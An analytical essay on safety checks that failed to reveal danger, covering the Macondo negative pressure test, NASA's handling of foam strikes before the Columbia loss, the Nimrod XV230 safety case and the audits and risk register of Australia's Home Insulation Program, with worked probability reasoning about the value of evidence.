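A team was on the rig ready to run a cement bond log, which uses sound waves to check how well cement has bonded to the steel casing. BP sent the team ashore without running it, following a decision tree that Rae and Alexander consider too generic for the conditions at Macondo. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, the commission concluded in its report that such logs should have been run even though they are of limited use in a well like this one. Without the log, the negative pressure test was the only check on the cement after the job.

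### Repeating a test until it passes

Rae and Alexander see double dipping in both the cement tests and the pressure tests. To see how quickly extra attempts weaken the evidence, suppose that a leaking well passes a single test 20% of the time and a sound well passes 95% of the time. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75.

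Now suppose the crew may try up to four times and stops at the first pass. If the attempts are independent, a leaking well fails all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so it passes 59% of the time. A sound well almost always passes, so the ratio drops to about 1.7.

| Attempts allowed | Leaking wells that pass | Sound wells that pass | Likelihood ratio of "passed" | Confidence after "passed" (from 80%) |
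| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 4.75 | 95% |
| 2 | 36% | 99.8% | 2.8 | 92% |
| 4 | 59% | Over 99.9% | 1.7 | 87% |
| 10 | 89% | Over 99.9% | 1.1 | 82% |

Extra attempts help leaking wells far more than sound ones, because nearly all sound wells pass the first time.

The last column applies to someone who hears only that the well passed. Someone who sees the full log, with three failures and a pass, should go from 80% confident that the well is sound to less than 0.5%, because each failure divides the odds by 16.

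The crew at Macondo, though, changed the test between attempts, which can be worse than repeating the same one. If the final attempt uses a blocked pipe, every leaking well that gets that far will pass, and the ratio for the whole procedure falls to 1.

### When repeating a test is right

Equipment breaks, and a crew that could never repeat a test would abandon sound wells because of faulty gauges. The crew was right to fix the annular preventer and try again. The Chief Counsel's team thinks the crew should also have reopened the seal, pumped the remaining spacer out of the way and restarted the test.

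Voiding a test doesn't always weaken the evidence. If a fault is equally common in tests of sound and leaking wells, and the crew voids every affected test, including those that seem to pass, the next valid test keeps its full ratio of 4.75. The evidence weakens when people look for faults only after a failure, because they can find something odd about almost any test if they look hard enough.

A repeat test is therefore justified only if the crew decided beforehand what counts as a failure and what would void the result. At Macondo, a rule voiding any test in which the two pipes showed different pressures would have thrown out the pass on the kill line. No list will cover every fault, but a crew can agree to treat an unexplained failure as real until someone has found the fault and fixed it.

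The *Chief Counsel's Report* recommends that written procedures include the expected pressures and volumes, the criteria for passing and instructions for dealing with odd readings. According to the trade magazine JPT, Stan Christman, a retired ExxonMobil engineering adviser, similarly concluded that a test like this should come with the expected pressure, the volume of fluid to bleed off and an objective criterion for judging the result.

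## The space shuttle Columbia: foam strikes reviewed and accepted

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the strike on film the next day. But tanks had shed foam on most earlier flights, and reviewers had repeatedly concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Unlike the crew at Macondo, who had no written criteria for passing their test, NASA had a written limit on debris, but its reviewers came to judge foam strikes by comparing them with earlier ones.

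### A limit of no debris

The tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen, and the foam kept ice from forming on its cold surface. Ice could have broken off and damaged the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. Fragile tiles protected the orbiter's underside from the heat of re-entry, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) protected the front edges of its wings.

NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris during launch, apart from slight wear caused by heating. NASA therefore required the heat shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a one-gram paper clip falling 80 centimetres. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged the orbiter on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA replaced more than 300 tiles.

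Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam, shaped by hand, where the orbiter's front struts met the tank. When NASA classed a foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly", a specific part of the organisation had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA dealt with four of the losses as follows (flight numbers do not follow launch order).

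| Flight | Foam lost | How NASA dealt with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 × 12 inch piece of the ramp | Closed the anomaly because it had repaired the orbiter |
| STS-35, December 1990 | About ten patches elsewhere on the tank | Closed it because damage had not increased and was "not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 × 10 inch piece of the ramp | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk"; another decided foam loss was not a safety issue |
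| STS-112, October 2002 | 12-inch-long piece of the ramp | Declared no anomaly; asked for a study, due after the next launch |

None of these reasons depended on whether foam could destroy an orbiter. NASA repaired the tiles after STS-7, but it could have done so even if the next strike was going to be fatal. After STS-35, it compared the damage with damage from earlier flights, but that comparison did not show how much damage an orbiter could survive.

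The two verdicts after STS-50 contradict each other on whether there was a danger. NASA's definitions allowed either verdict only if engineers understood the threat, but they did not know why the foam came off. After an earlier ramp loss in 1990, they had made small holes in the foam to release trapped gas, but the foam kept coming off.

Rae and Alexander found no direct evidence that "accepted risk" meant managers had knowingly accepted a serious danger. In their reading, each review renewed NASA's confidence that the risk from foam was low.

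### The 99% estimate

Managers met on October 31, 2002, to decide whether the next flight, STS-113, was ready to launch. The head of the tank project argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office also presented a report estimating a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, although nobody had fixed anything since STS-112.

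The office based its figure on 61 flights, from after the last ramp loss it knew of up to STS-112. It appears to have counted one loss among 122 ramps, two per flight. Correcting the count one step at a time gives a very different answer:

| Method of counting | Losses | Chance of loss per flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both ramps, 61 flights | 1 in 122 ramps | 0.8% |
| Left ramp only | 1 in 61 flights | 1.6% |
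| Every flight up to STS-112 | 4 in 111 | 3.6% |
| Only flights with usable pictures | 4 in 71 | 5.6% |
| Including two losses nobody had noticed | 6 in 71 | 8.5% |
| Including Columbia's last flight | 7 in 72 | 9.7% |

Averaging over the two ramps halved the rate, because nobody had ever seen the right ramp lose foam. Starting the count just after a known loss left out all three earlier losses NASA knew about. The office also treated flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss. A missing picture is equally likely whether or not the ramp lost foam, unless the loss affected the camera, so the office should have left those flights out of the count.

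The final row is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's estimate of about 10%. It includes the accident, so NASA could not have calculated it in 2002. But NASA already had the information for the 5.6% figure, and could have reached 8.5% by looking again at its own photographs. The difference mattered because NASA planned ten flights over the next 16 months. The chance of at least one ramp loss in ten flights is about 10% if the risk per flight is 1%, but 65% if the risk per flight is 10%.

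Missing pictures can also make things look worse than they are. Five of the seven known ramp losses were on Columbia's flights, and the Board concluded that this was probably because Columbia's ramp was photographed more often. Cameras had captured the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 flights and on only 14 of Discovery's 30. The losses had at first looked to the Board like a pattern that NASA should have noticed.

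At the meeting, NASA's head of safety questioned the argument for flying. The participants then changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", and NASA flew the next two missions without changing the tank. Linda Ham, a shuttle manager who had attended, reread the argument during Columbia's last flight and told her boss it "was lousy then and still is". Yet she continued to treat foam as harmless, so her confidence evidently did not depend on that argument.

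### What 87 safe flights showed

Managers' confidence came largely from past success. Challenger exploded on the 25th shuttle flight, in 1986, and Columbia broke up on the 113th, so there were 87 flights in between without a disaster. If each flight had a 1% risk of disaster, independent of the others, the chance of such a run would be:

0.99⁸⁷ ≈ 0.42

With a risk of one in 1,000, the chance would be 92%. The 87 flights therefore favour the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of only 2.2. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should become 69% confident in the lower one, which leaves a 31% chance that the shuttle was ten times as dangerous.

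The record showed even less about foam. Flights on which the ramp stayed intact would have ended safely whether or not a piece of it could destroy an orbiter, so only flights on which the ramp broke could help show whether it could. Six such flights are known from before Columbia's last launch, including two on which nobody noticed the loss at the time. On one of the six, STS-112, the foam hit a booster rocket rather than the orbiter. Even if one ramp loss in ten were fatal, there would be a 53% chance of six in a row without disaster.

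Some flights that landed safely still gave evidence of danger. In December 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis during the launch of STS-27R. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later told the Board that the heat might otherwise have burned through. Anyone counting disasters would have recorded that flight as a success. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the Challenger accident, had objected to similar reasoning about the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, and NASA took the safe return of those flights as evidence of safety. Feynman regarded the erosion as a sign that something was wrong, because the O-rings were not meant to erode.

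According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA received this warning again in 1999, when a team it had set up to assess the shuttle concluded that the programme was wrongly using past success to justify more risk.

### The Crater model

After the strike on Columbia, engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. They estimated that a piece of foam up to 20 inches long had hit the wing at about 500 miles per hour, but no camera had a clear view of where it landed. A Boeing engineer used a model called Crater to estimate how far the foam had penetrated the tiles:

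depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the foam, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments. If a piece's length and diameter both double while its density and speed stay the same, the predicted depth also doubles.

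Nobody had checked whether this held for large pieces. The test projectiles were at most 3 cubic inches, while the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. The Board explains that NASA had not tested larger pieces because it did not believe they could hit the orbiter. Yet the last of these tests was in 1999, 16 years after STS-7 lost a 19-inch piece of the ramp.

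For Columbia, Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this prediction. Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles, so engineers considered it conservative. Crater also did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The team therefore assumed that the foam had stopped at that layer.

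Both reasons had some basis, but neither showed that the foam had stopped. Crater's overestimates for small pieces did not show that it would also overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times as large. The dense layer would have slowed the foam, but nobody had tested whether it could stop a piece of that size.

The way the team interpreted Crater's results also made it hard for any prediction to cause alarm. Crater was conservative, meaning that it tended to overestimate damage, so a prediction of shallow damage would have been reassuring. When it instead predicted a deep gouge, the engineers attributed the depth to that same tendency. A conservative model can help show that a vehicle is safe when it predicts little damage, but a prediction of severe damage leaves the question open and calls for better evidence.

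Crater was also about tiles, but the foam fatally breached the heat shield on the wing's leading edge, where the RCC panels were, according to the Board's executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now. For those panels, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios, foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would survive and did no further analysis of it.

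### From the engineers to the mission managers

The Debris Assessment Team knew how uncertain its work was and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA staff made three requests for pictures. On January 22, Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped the preparations after asking several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. One of its leaders heard from a contractor's manager that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". To establish that need, the engineers would have had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without the pictures.

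The Board found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof, requiring engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe rather than that it was safe. The burden of proof decides the outcome when evidence is inconclusive, so the engineers' lack of information made it harder for them to stop the flight. An analysis that cannot rule out a hole in the wing leads to more investigation if engineers must prove safety, but to a normal landing if they must prove danger.

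The uncertainty then faded as the findings moved up the organisation. At 7 am on January 24, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater had never been tested on anything so large. They concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

An hour later, McCormack summarised this for the mission managers without the team's charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, and said that one case was unfinished. But he called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and did not mention that the foam was far outside its tested range. Ham asked whether "no burn through" meant no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question. The room's log recorded that there appeared to be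 no safety issue, and the official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

The finding "our analysis did not show a danger" had become "there is no danger". The first statement could be true even if the analysis was very poor, and a manager could judge the second only by knowing how good the analysis was. The night before the meeting, a flight director had emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Rae and Alexander therefore regard the team's work as informative to the team but probatively blind by the time it reached decision-makers.

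Better evidence may have been available. Nobody knows whether military pictures would have shown the hole, and no one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good such pictures could be. NASA later concluded that two astronauts could easily have inspected the wing on a spacewalk. A NASA study for the Board found that Atlantis could have been ready to launch by February 10, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the means to clean their air. The Board considered a rescue challenging but feasible if NASA had confirmed the damage within the first week, although Ham had argued that nothing could be done about any damage.

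### Normalisation of deviance

In her 1996 book on Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation for decisions like these, which she called the "normalisation of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes this as people at NASA gradually coming to regard something abnormal as normal. Vaughan also wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents in the Board's report.

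Her account explains the long history better than probative blindness does. In 1981, foam damage alarmed engineers. By 2002, managers regarded it as a maintenance problem, and the ramp loss on STS-112 was the first known one that they noticed but did not class as an anomaly. No single faulty analysis would explain that change. Her account also helps explain why nobody fired large pieces of foam at an orbiter's tiles, since people rarely commission tests of something they see as routine.

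Normalisation explains less of what happened after the strike on Columbia. The engineers classed the strike as outside previous experience, worked through a holiday weekend and asked for pictures. Their model, Crater, also gave an alarming result. That result turned into reassurance through the way the team discounted Crater and the way McCormack reported the work. Vaughan's related idea of "structural secrecy", or poor communication between layers of an organisation, applies to the reporting but not to the team's reading of the model. A gradual change in attitudes does not explain the arithmetic behind the 99% estimate either, though it may explain why nobody at the meeting checked it.

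The two accounts conflict only in part. Rae and Alexander do not offer probative blindness as a theory of why accidents happen, and they list strong prior belief in safety as one of its causes, which normalisation can produce. But the accounts imply different remedies. If normalisation was the main problem, NASA needed to enforce its original limit and treat every foam loss as a new violation. That would have forced it to keep investigating, but its engineers could still have cleared each flight with a model tested only on small debris. To prevent that, they also needed to fire ramp-sized pieces of foam at tiles and RCC panels and decide beforehand how much damage would ground the shuttle.

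## The Nimrod safety case: a report written to confirm a belief

NASA cleared the shuttle's foam losses one flight at a time. Since 2002, British regulations have required a single overall argument that a military aircraft is safe, called a safety case. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) finished one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod in 2005. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The safety case had listed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but nobody had assessed it properly.

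### Claims, argument and evidence

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as covering only a given use in a given setting. The argument in a safety case is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe for maritime patrol". Smaller claims support it, and each of the smallest claims rests on evidence, such as test results or inspection records. For a fire hazard, one branch might claim that leaking fuel can't reach a hot pipe, and another that the crew could put out a fire if it did.

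The links in the tree matter as much as the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument that works through a list of hazards also needs evidence that the list is complete. If engineers have controlled nine hazards and missed a tenth, all nine branches can be sound while the main claim is false.

Safety cases became common in Britain because regulators could not write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with technology. In 1988, explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that required safety cases offshore. Operators must identify the dangers of their own activities and show how they control them. AI developers have recently begun to write safety cases too.

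A neat tree diagram can hide gaps. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, gave the example of a diagram containing the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". The evidence for this claim is the hazard log, a list of hazards and what engineers have done about each one, and the diagram looks the same whatever the log contains.

### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service, in 1969. On its last flight, it refuelled in mid-air, and eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew got warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning.

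The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave then led an independent inquiry for the government and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary, which traces the fire to three design decisions. In about 1969, the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air through a compartment near a fuel tank. In about 1979, it connected a cooling system that drew on the same hot air. In about 1989, it made in-flight refuelling equipment a permanent part of the aircraft.

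Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the duct. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling, a joint between pipes. If the fuel did overflow, perhaps nothing on the aircraft had broken. The fuel would have escaped through a valve that was working correctly, and the duct was as hot as its designers intended. Checking each part for faults would not have exposed this danger. Someone had to consider what would happen if fuel from one part reached another, and a safety case was a good opportunity to do that.

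### How the safety case was made

BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the MOD team that managed the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance puts the cost at £400,000.

Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork documenting what they already believed. But as with the shuttle's safe flights, the record was less reassuring than it seemed. Aircraft with all three design features had been flying for only about 15 years. Even if that fleet averaged one fatal fire every 20 years, there would be a 47% chance of none in the first 15.

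When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was both. According to the executive summary, BAE Systems gave its customer and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

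Leaving so many hazards open would have limited the value of even excellent work on the others. Suppose an unsafe aircraft has one fatal hazard, which is as likely as any other to be among the 40% left open, and that engineers always recognise it if they assess it. They would still miss it 40% of the time. If they report finding nothing fatal, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 1/0.4, or 2.5, which would raise confidence that the aircraft is safe from 80% to 91%. In practice the ratio would probably be lower, since people tend to leave the most difficult problems until last.

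The MOD team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of them. The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, which would have led to further action.

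After the Review came out, BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised. Its failure to disclose the open hazards was concealment rather than probative blindness, because somebody knew the work was unfinished. But knowing that is different from knowing that the aircraft was dangerous. If the people at BAE Systems thought the Nimrod was safe anyway, they could have seen the missing work as a contractual problem rather than a threat to anyone's life.

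### If the authors had known about the danger

The Military Aviation Authority lists some of the errors in the safety case. These errors show how different the safety case would have been if the people who wrote it had known the aircraft was dangerous.

| Subject | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire protection in the compartment | Detection and suppression systems | Neither |
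| Use of the hot-air duct | Only while starting the engines | Routinely throughout flight |
| Insulation on the ducts | Kept the surface cooler than the air inside | Had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988 |
| Fuel escaping during refuelling | Danger to the compartment not identified | Known from earlier flights to run back along the fuselage and get inside |

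If the table's middle column had been correct, the safety case would have described a compartment where fuel could meet a hot pipe, with no means of detecting or putting out the fire. It could hardly have called that tolerable. It would have had to recommend changing the design, or restricting how crews used the aircraft until the design was changed.

They could have learned all of this without new research. Looking inside the compartment would have shown that it had no fire suppression system, and the aircrew knew when the duct was in use. Maintenance records would have revealed the error about leaks. If the predicted rate is read as a rate per aircraft, more than 3,400 Nimrods would have to fly around the clock to produce 30 leaks a year. But the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

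The reassuring entries were therefore very weak evidence, because the safety case described this aircraft in the same words that could have described one with a cool, well-protected compartment.

The open hazards were more informative, because they showed that BAE Systems had not finished the argument for the Nimrod's safety. A careful reader of the reports could have seen that. The open hazards didn't show that the Nimrod was dangerous, since a contractor in a hurry can leave hazards open on a safe aircraft too. QinetiQ's signature didn't reflect even the unfinished argument, because its representatives had not read the reports. They would have signed just as readily if the entry for H73 had predicted a fatal fire.

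In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". It was a chance to check the safety case against a real failure while there was still time to change both the safety case and the aircraft.

### Safety cases or "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond the Nimrod. Military safety cases were often too long, and the MOD routinely paid outside consultants to write them, some of whom might never have seen the aircraft. Audits tended to check the process of producing a safety case rather than whether it was right. Above all, authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

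Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended that the MOD write shorter ones itself, with a major role for those who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

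Rae and Alexander doubt that a new name would help, and one of their own cases supports them. In 2009, officials running Australia's home insulation programme held workshops to identify risks and hired consultants to help write a risk register. Early discussions had covered training, competence and workplace safety, but the finished register included none of them. Four installers later died, and a lack of training and supervision played a part in every death. Although the document was called a risk register and was written to identify risks, it left out the most important ones.

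Changing a safety case's main claim might help more than changing its title. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York advised Haddon-Cave that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should identify where work remains. Having to list the remaining work would make it harder for an author to ignore 40% of the hazards, though the list would help only if the customer read it.

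### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" to mean an argument for why a system is safe, and worries that people who set out to write one are prone to confirmation bias. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, argued that requiring companies to follow a specific process avoids this bias, because the company doesn't select what to show the regulator or leave out negative evidence.

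In the same thread, Andrew Rae said she was also concerned that a regulator who reads the argument may adopt its writers' way of thinking instead of challenging it. Peter Ladkin (2014) asked in reply why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf.

The five errors in the table seem to support Leveson, because they all made the aircraft look safer than it was, whereas careless but unbiased authors should sometimes make it look more dangerous. But the list may be skewed. Investigators who want to know why a safety case missed a fire will naturally list the errors that hid the fire, and may have no reason to mention an overestimate of some unrelated risk. A fair test would count the errors in both directions across the whole safety case.

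The Boeing 787 is a problem for the other half of her argument. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration followed an agreed certification plan and still accepted a nail test on a cool, ungrounded battery. A required process can stop a company from hiding a bad result, but someone still has to choose the test conditions and interpret what happens, and people who expect a pass can do both badly without breaking any rule. This also partly answers Ladkin, since some of the reviewers who missed the problem were Boeing engineers acting for the regulator.

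Confirmation bias may not be the whole problem. A contributor to another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, suggested that people sometimes accept a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it. This second bias affects readers more than authors. Haddon-Cave similarly complained that contractors wrote long reports partly for their "thud factor".

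### Arguing against the case

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, but their remedy is to make safety cases more demanding. They want authors to search for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. A defeater can show that the evidence is too weak to support a claim, or it can be evidence that the claim is false. Authors can also write a "countercase", which argues for the opposite of the main claim. Some doubts will always remain, but the authors must have examined and consciously accepted them.

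For the Nimrod, a countercase would have started from the claim that the aircraft was likely to catch fire in flight. Whoever wrote it would have looked for places where fuel could reach something hot, and would soon have come to the compartment with the duct. The maintenance records would have been a defeater for the predicted leak rate.

This seems a better answer to Leveson than a new name, because it gives someone the job of finding what is wrong. But it depends on who does that job, since a team that already believes an aircraft is safe can list weak objections and answer them all. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against bias, but note that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. The Nimrod safety case had an outside reviewer, QinetiQ, but it did not read the material it was supposed to review.

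*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes building the argument from studies meant to find hazards, such as fault tree analysis. Engineers would then have tried to show that the system is dangerous before arguing that it is safe, which should reduce the bias. The paper does not address whether the evidence from those studies is any good. That would have been a serious gap for the Nimrod, because BAE Systems did find the fire hazard from the duct and numbered it H73, but nobody then assessed it properly.

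### Do safety cases make systems safer?

In *Safety Cases*, Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins reject some of Leveson's criticisms but find the one about confirmation bias credible. They think it is mostly unknown whether safety activities work or are worth their cost.

Both critics and defenders of safety cases cite the Nimrod accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which people spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. These views are compatible, since a bad safety case can do harm even if a good one would have saved the aircraft. But one accident can't show how often safety cases succeed or fail, and nobody investigates the flights that a good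 safety case kept safe.

Low accident rates in industries that use safety cases don't settle whether safety cases prevent accidents either. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) cites work by McDermid and Rae, who could not satisfactorily explain how systems became so safe when the techniques for making them safe were inadequate and often poorly applied. If safety comes mainly from something else, such as experienced designers or lessons from earlier accidents, an industry could have a good record even if its safety cases were useless. The same paper cites research suggesting that assurance cases can help people from different disciplines work together, which is a real benefit but not evidence of fewer accidents.

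Researchers could get better evidence of how well reviewers check safety cases, without waiting for accidents, by planting errors in a copy of one. For example, they could add a fire suppression system that the aircraft doesn't have. They could then count how many errors each reviewer finds, since a reviewer who signs without reading would find none.

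## Audits and checklists that record paperwork

The Nimrod's outside reviewer signed off a safety case without reading it. Auditors in Australia's Home Insulation Program did check documents, but a company could have its paperwork in order while its installers worked in dangerous roofs. The government paid for insulation in more than a million homes between February 2009 and February 2010, and four young installers died. A public inquiry found that they would have lived if the government had designed and run the programme properly, according to The Conversation's *Royal Commission says insulation deaths were fault of the government’s program*.

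Prime Minister Kevin Rudd announced the programme on February 3, 2009, to create jobs during the global financial crisis. According to *The Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017), two officials had a long weekend to design and cost it, and were told not to consult the industry. Until then, Australian companies had insulated about 70,000 existing homes a year. In most of the country, the only qualification installers needed was a basic construction safety card, which they could get online in about an hour.

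The Australian National Audit Office's *Home Insulation Program* (2010) reports that the environment department, which ran the programme, planned for about 90,000 homes a month from July, but claims were well above that rate by mid-August. The industry grew from about 200 firms to more than 10,000 registered ones. From July, the government paid installers directly instead of reimbursing householders, so an installer's claim was usually the only evidence it had of the work.

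### How injured installers left the risk register

On February 18, officials from the department met manufacturers and builders. Peter Ruz, who represented makers of glass wool and rock wool, brought up New Zealand, where three people had been electrocuted in 2007 while stapling foil insulation under their floors, because the staples pierced live cables. Ruz recalled that Kevin Keeffe, the official who chaired the meeting, quickly moved on. Keeffe said that officials had noted the concern, and that he had been trying to stop manufacturers from disparaging one another's products.

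A rival might criticise foil whether or not it was dangerous, so Ruz's opinion of it was weak evidence. But anyone could check whether the three people had died, and how. Ruz emailed the details to the department the next day. Rae and Alexander found that staff did not look for more information about the deaths after the meeting, which they take as a strong sign that the warning had not changed anyone's mind.

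Keeffe later explained setting the New Zealand deaths aside on the grounds that the victims were untrained householders working under floors, whereas the Australian programme would use trained and supervised installers from certified firms, working in ceilings. The difference was real, but Padula notes that a professional installer had died in similar circumstances in New Zealand two years earlier.

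Early drafts of the programme's risk register included injuries to installers. The entry disappeared between 10:54 am and 12:05 pm on March 27, 2009, according to The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws*, which draws on the commission's report. Nobody restored it until after the first installer died that October.

Margaret Coaldrake of the consultancy Minter Ellison was in charge of the register. She told the commission that it covered risks to the federal government, or Commonwealth, because "the Commonwealth cannot manage a risk for someone else". On that view, an installer's death was a risk for his employer to manage, which may explain why the entry was removed. The commissioner, Ian Hanger, rejected this view and held that the risks to the Commonwealth included risks to the safety of people working under its programme.

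The programme became more dangerous on March 31, four days after the entry disappeared. The department had planned to hire large regional firms to train and supervise installers under contract. At a meeting that day, officials coordinating the stimulus pushed for a different model, in which any registered company could deal directly with householders. Only supervisors would have to prove their competence, and industry experience or a qualification in an approved trade would be enough. Keeffe's reason for setting New Zealand aside had relied on the old plan. The department finalised the register on April 9.

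Readers of the finished register had little chance of noticing the gap. The register looked thorough because it ran to 20 pages and the department's assessment that month identified 18 extreme or high risks. The Australian National Audit Office found that officials had identified risks of fire and poor workmanship before the main phase began. But the register had no entry for injured installers, and readers couldn't tell whether its writers had considered that danger and dismissed it or lost the line while editing. A reader could have tested the register by looking for an entry that covered the New Zealand deaths.

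Nobody involved claimed to be the expert who should have done this. Rae and Alexander report that Minter Ellison's representatives told the commission they were only helping the department identify its own risks, while the department's representatives said they had hired Minter Ellison for its expertise. The department also had a full-time risk manager, whose job was mostly to run the process rather than to deal with the risks.

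### Checking papers and checking roofs

The department meant its audits to make up for easy registration. Between June and September 2009, companies judged their own eligibility and sent in documents only if the department asked. The department had three ways to check on them afterwards.

| Check | What it covered | Number by March 2010 | Average cost (Australian dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
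| Desktop audit | Documents on competence, workplace safety, insurance and completed jobs | 1,023 | 495 |
| Field audit | The same tests at the company's premises, to check its supervision and quality control | 21 | 1,585 |
| Roof inspection | Whether the insulation was there and met safety and quality standards | About 14,000 | 1,422 |

A roof inspection cost almost three times as much as a desktop audit. After the government cut the maximum insulation rebate from $1,600 to $1,200 in November, an inspection cost more than the rebate.

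Rae and Alexander write that inspectors visited fewer than 1% of installations before October 2009, and that the department prioritised desktop audits because it was looking for fraud. But the Australian National Audit Office reports that by September 17, surveyors had inspected 187 roofs and the programme's first audit contractor had done no desktop audits. The department seems to have done very little checking of either kind in the early months.

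The aim of the audits had also narrowed. According to Rae and Alexander, officials' early worries about "fraud" included incompetent installers, poor work and false certificates, but the resulting audits dealt only with money. This slightly overstates the point, because desktop audits also covered competence and workplace safety, though they did so by checking documents. Two supervisors with the same certificate could send in identical files even if one visited every job and the other never left the office.

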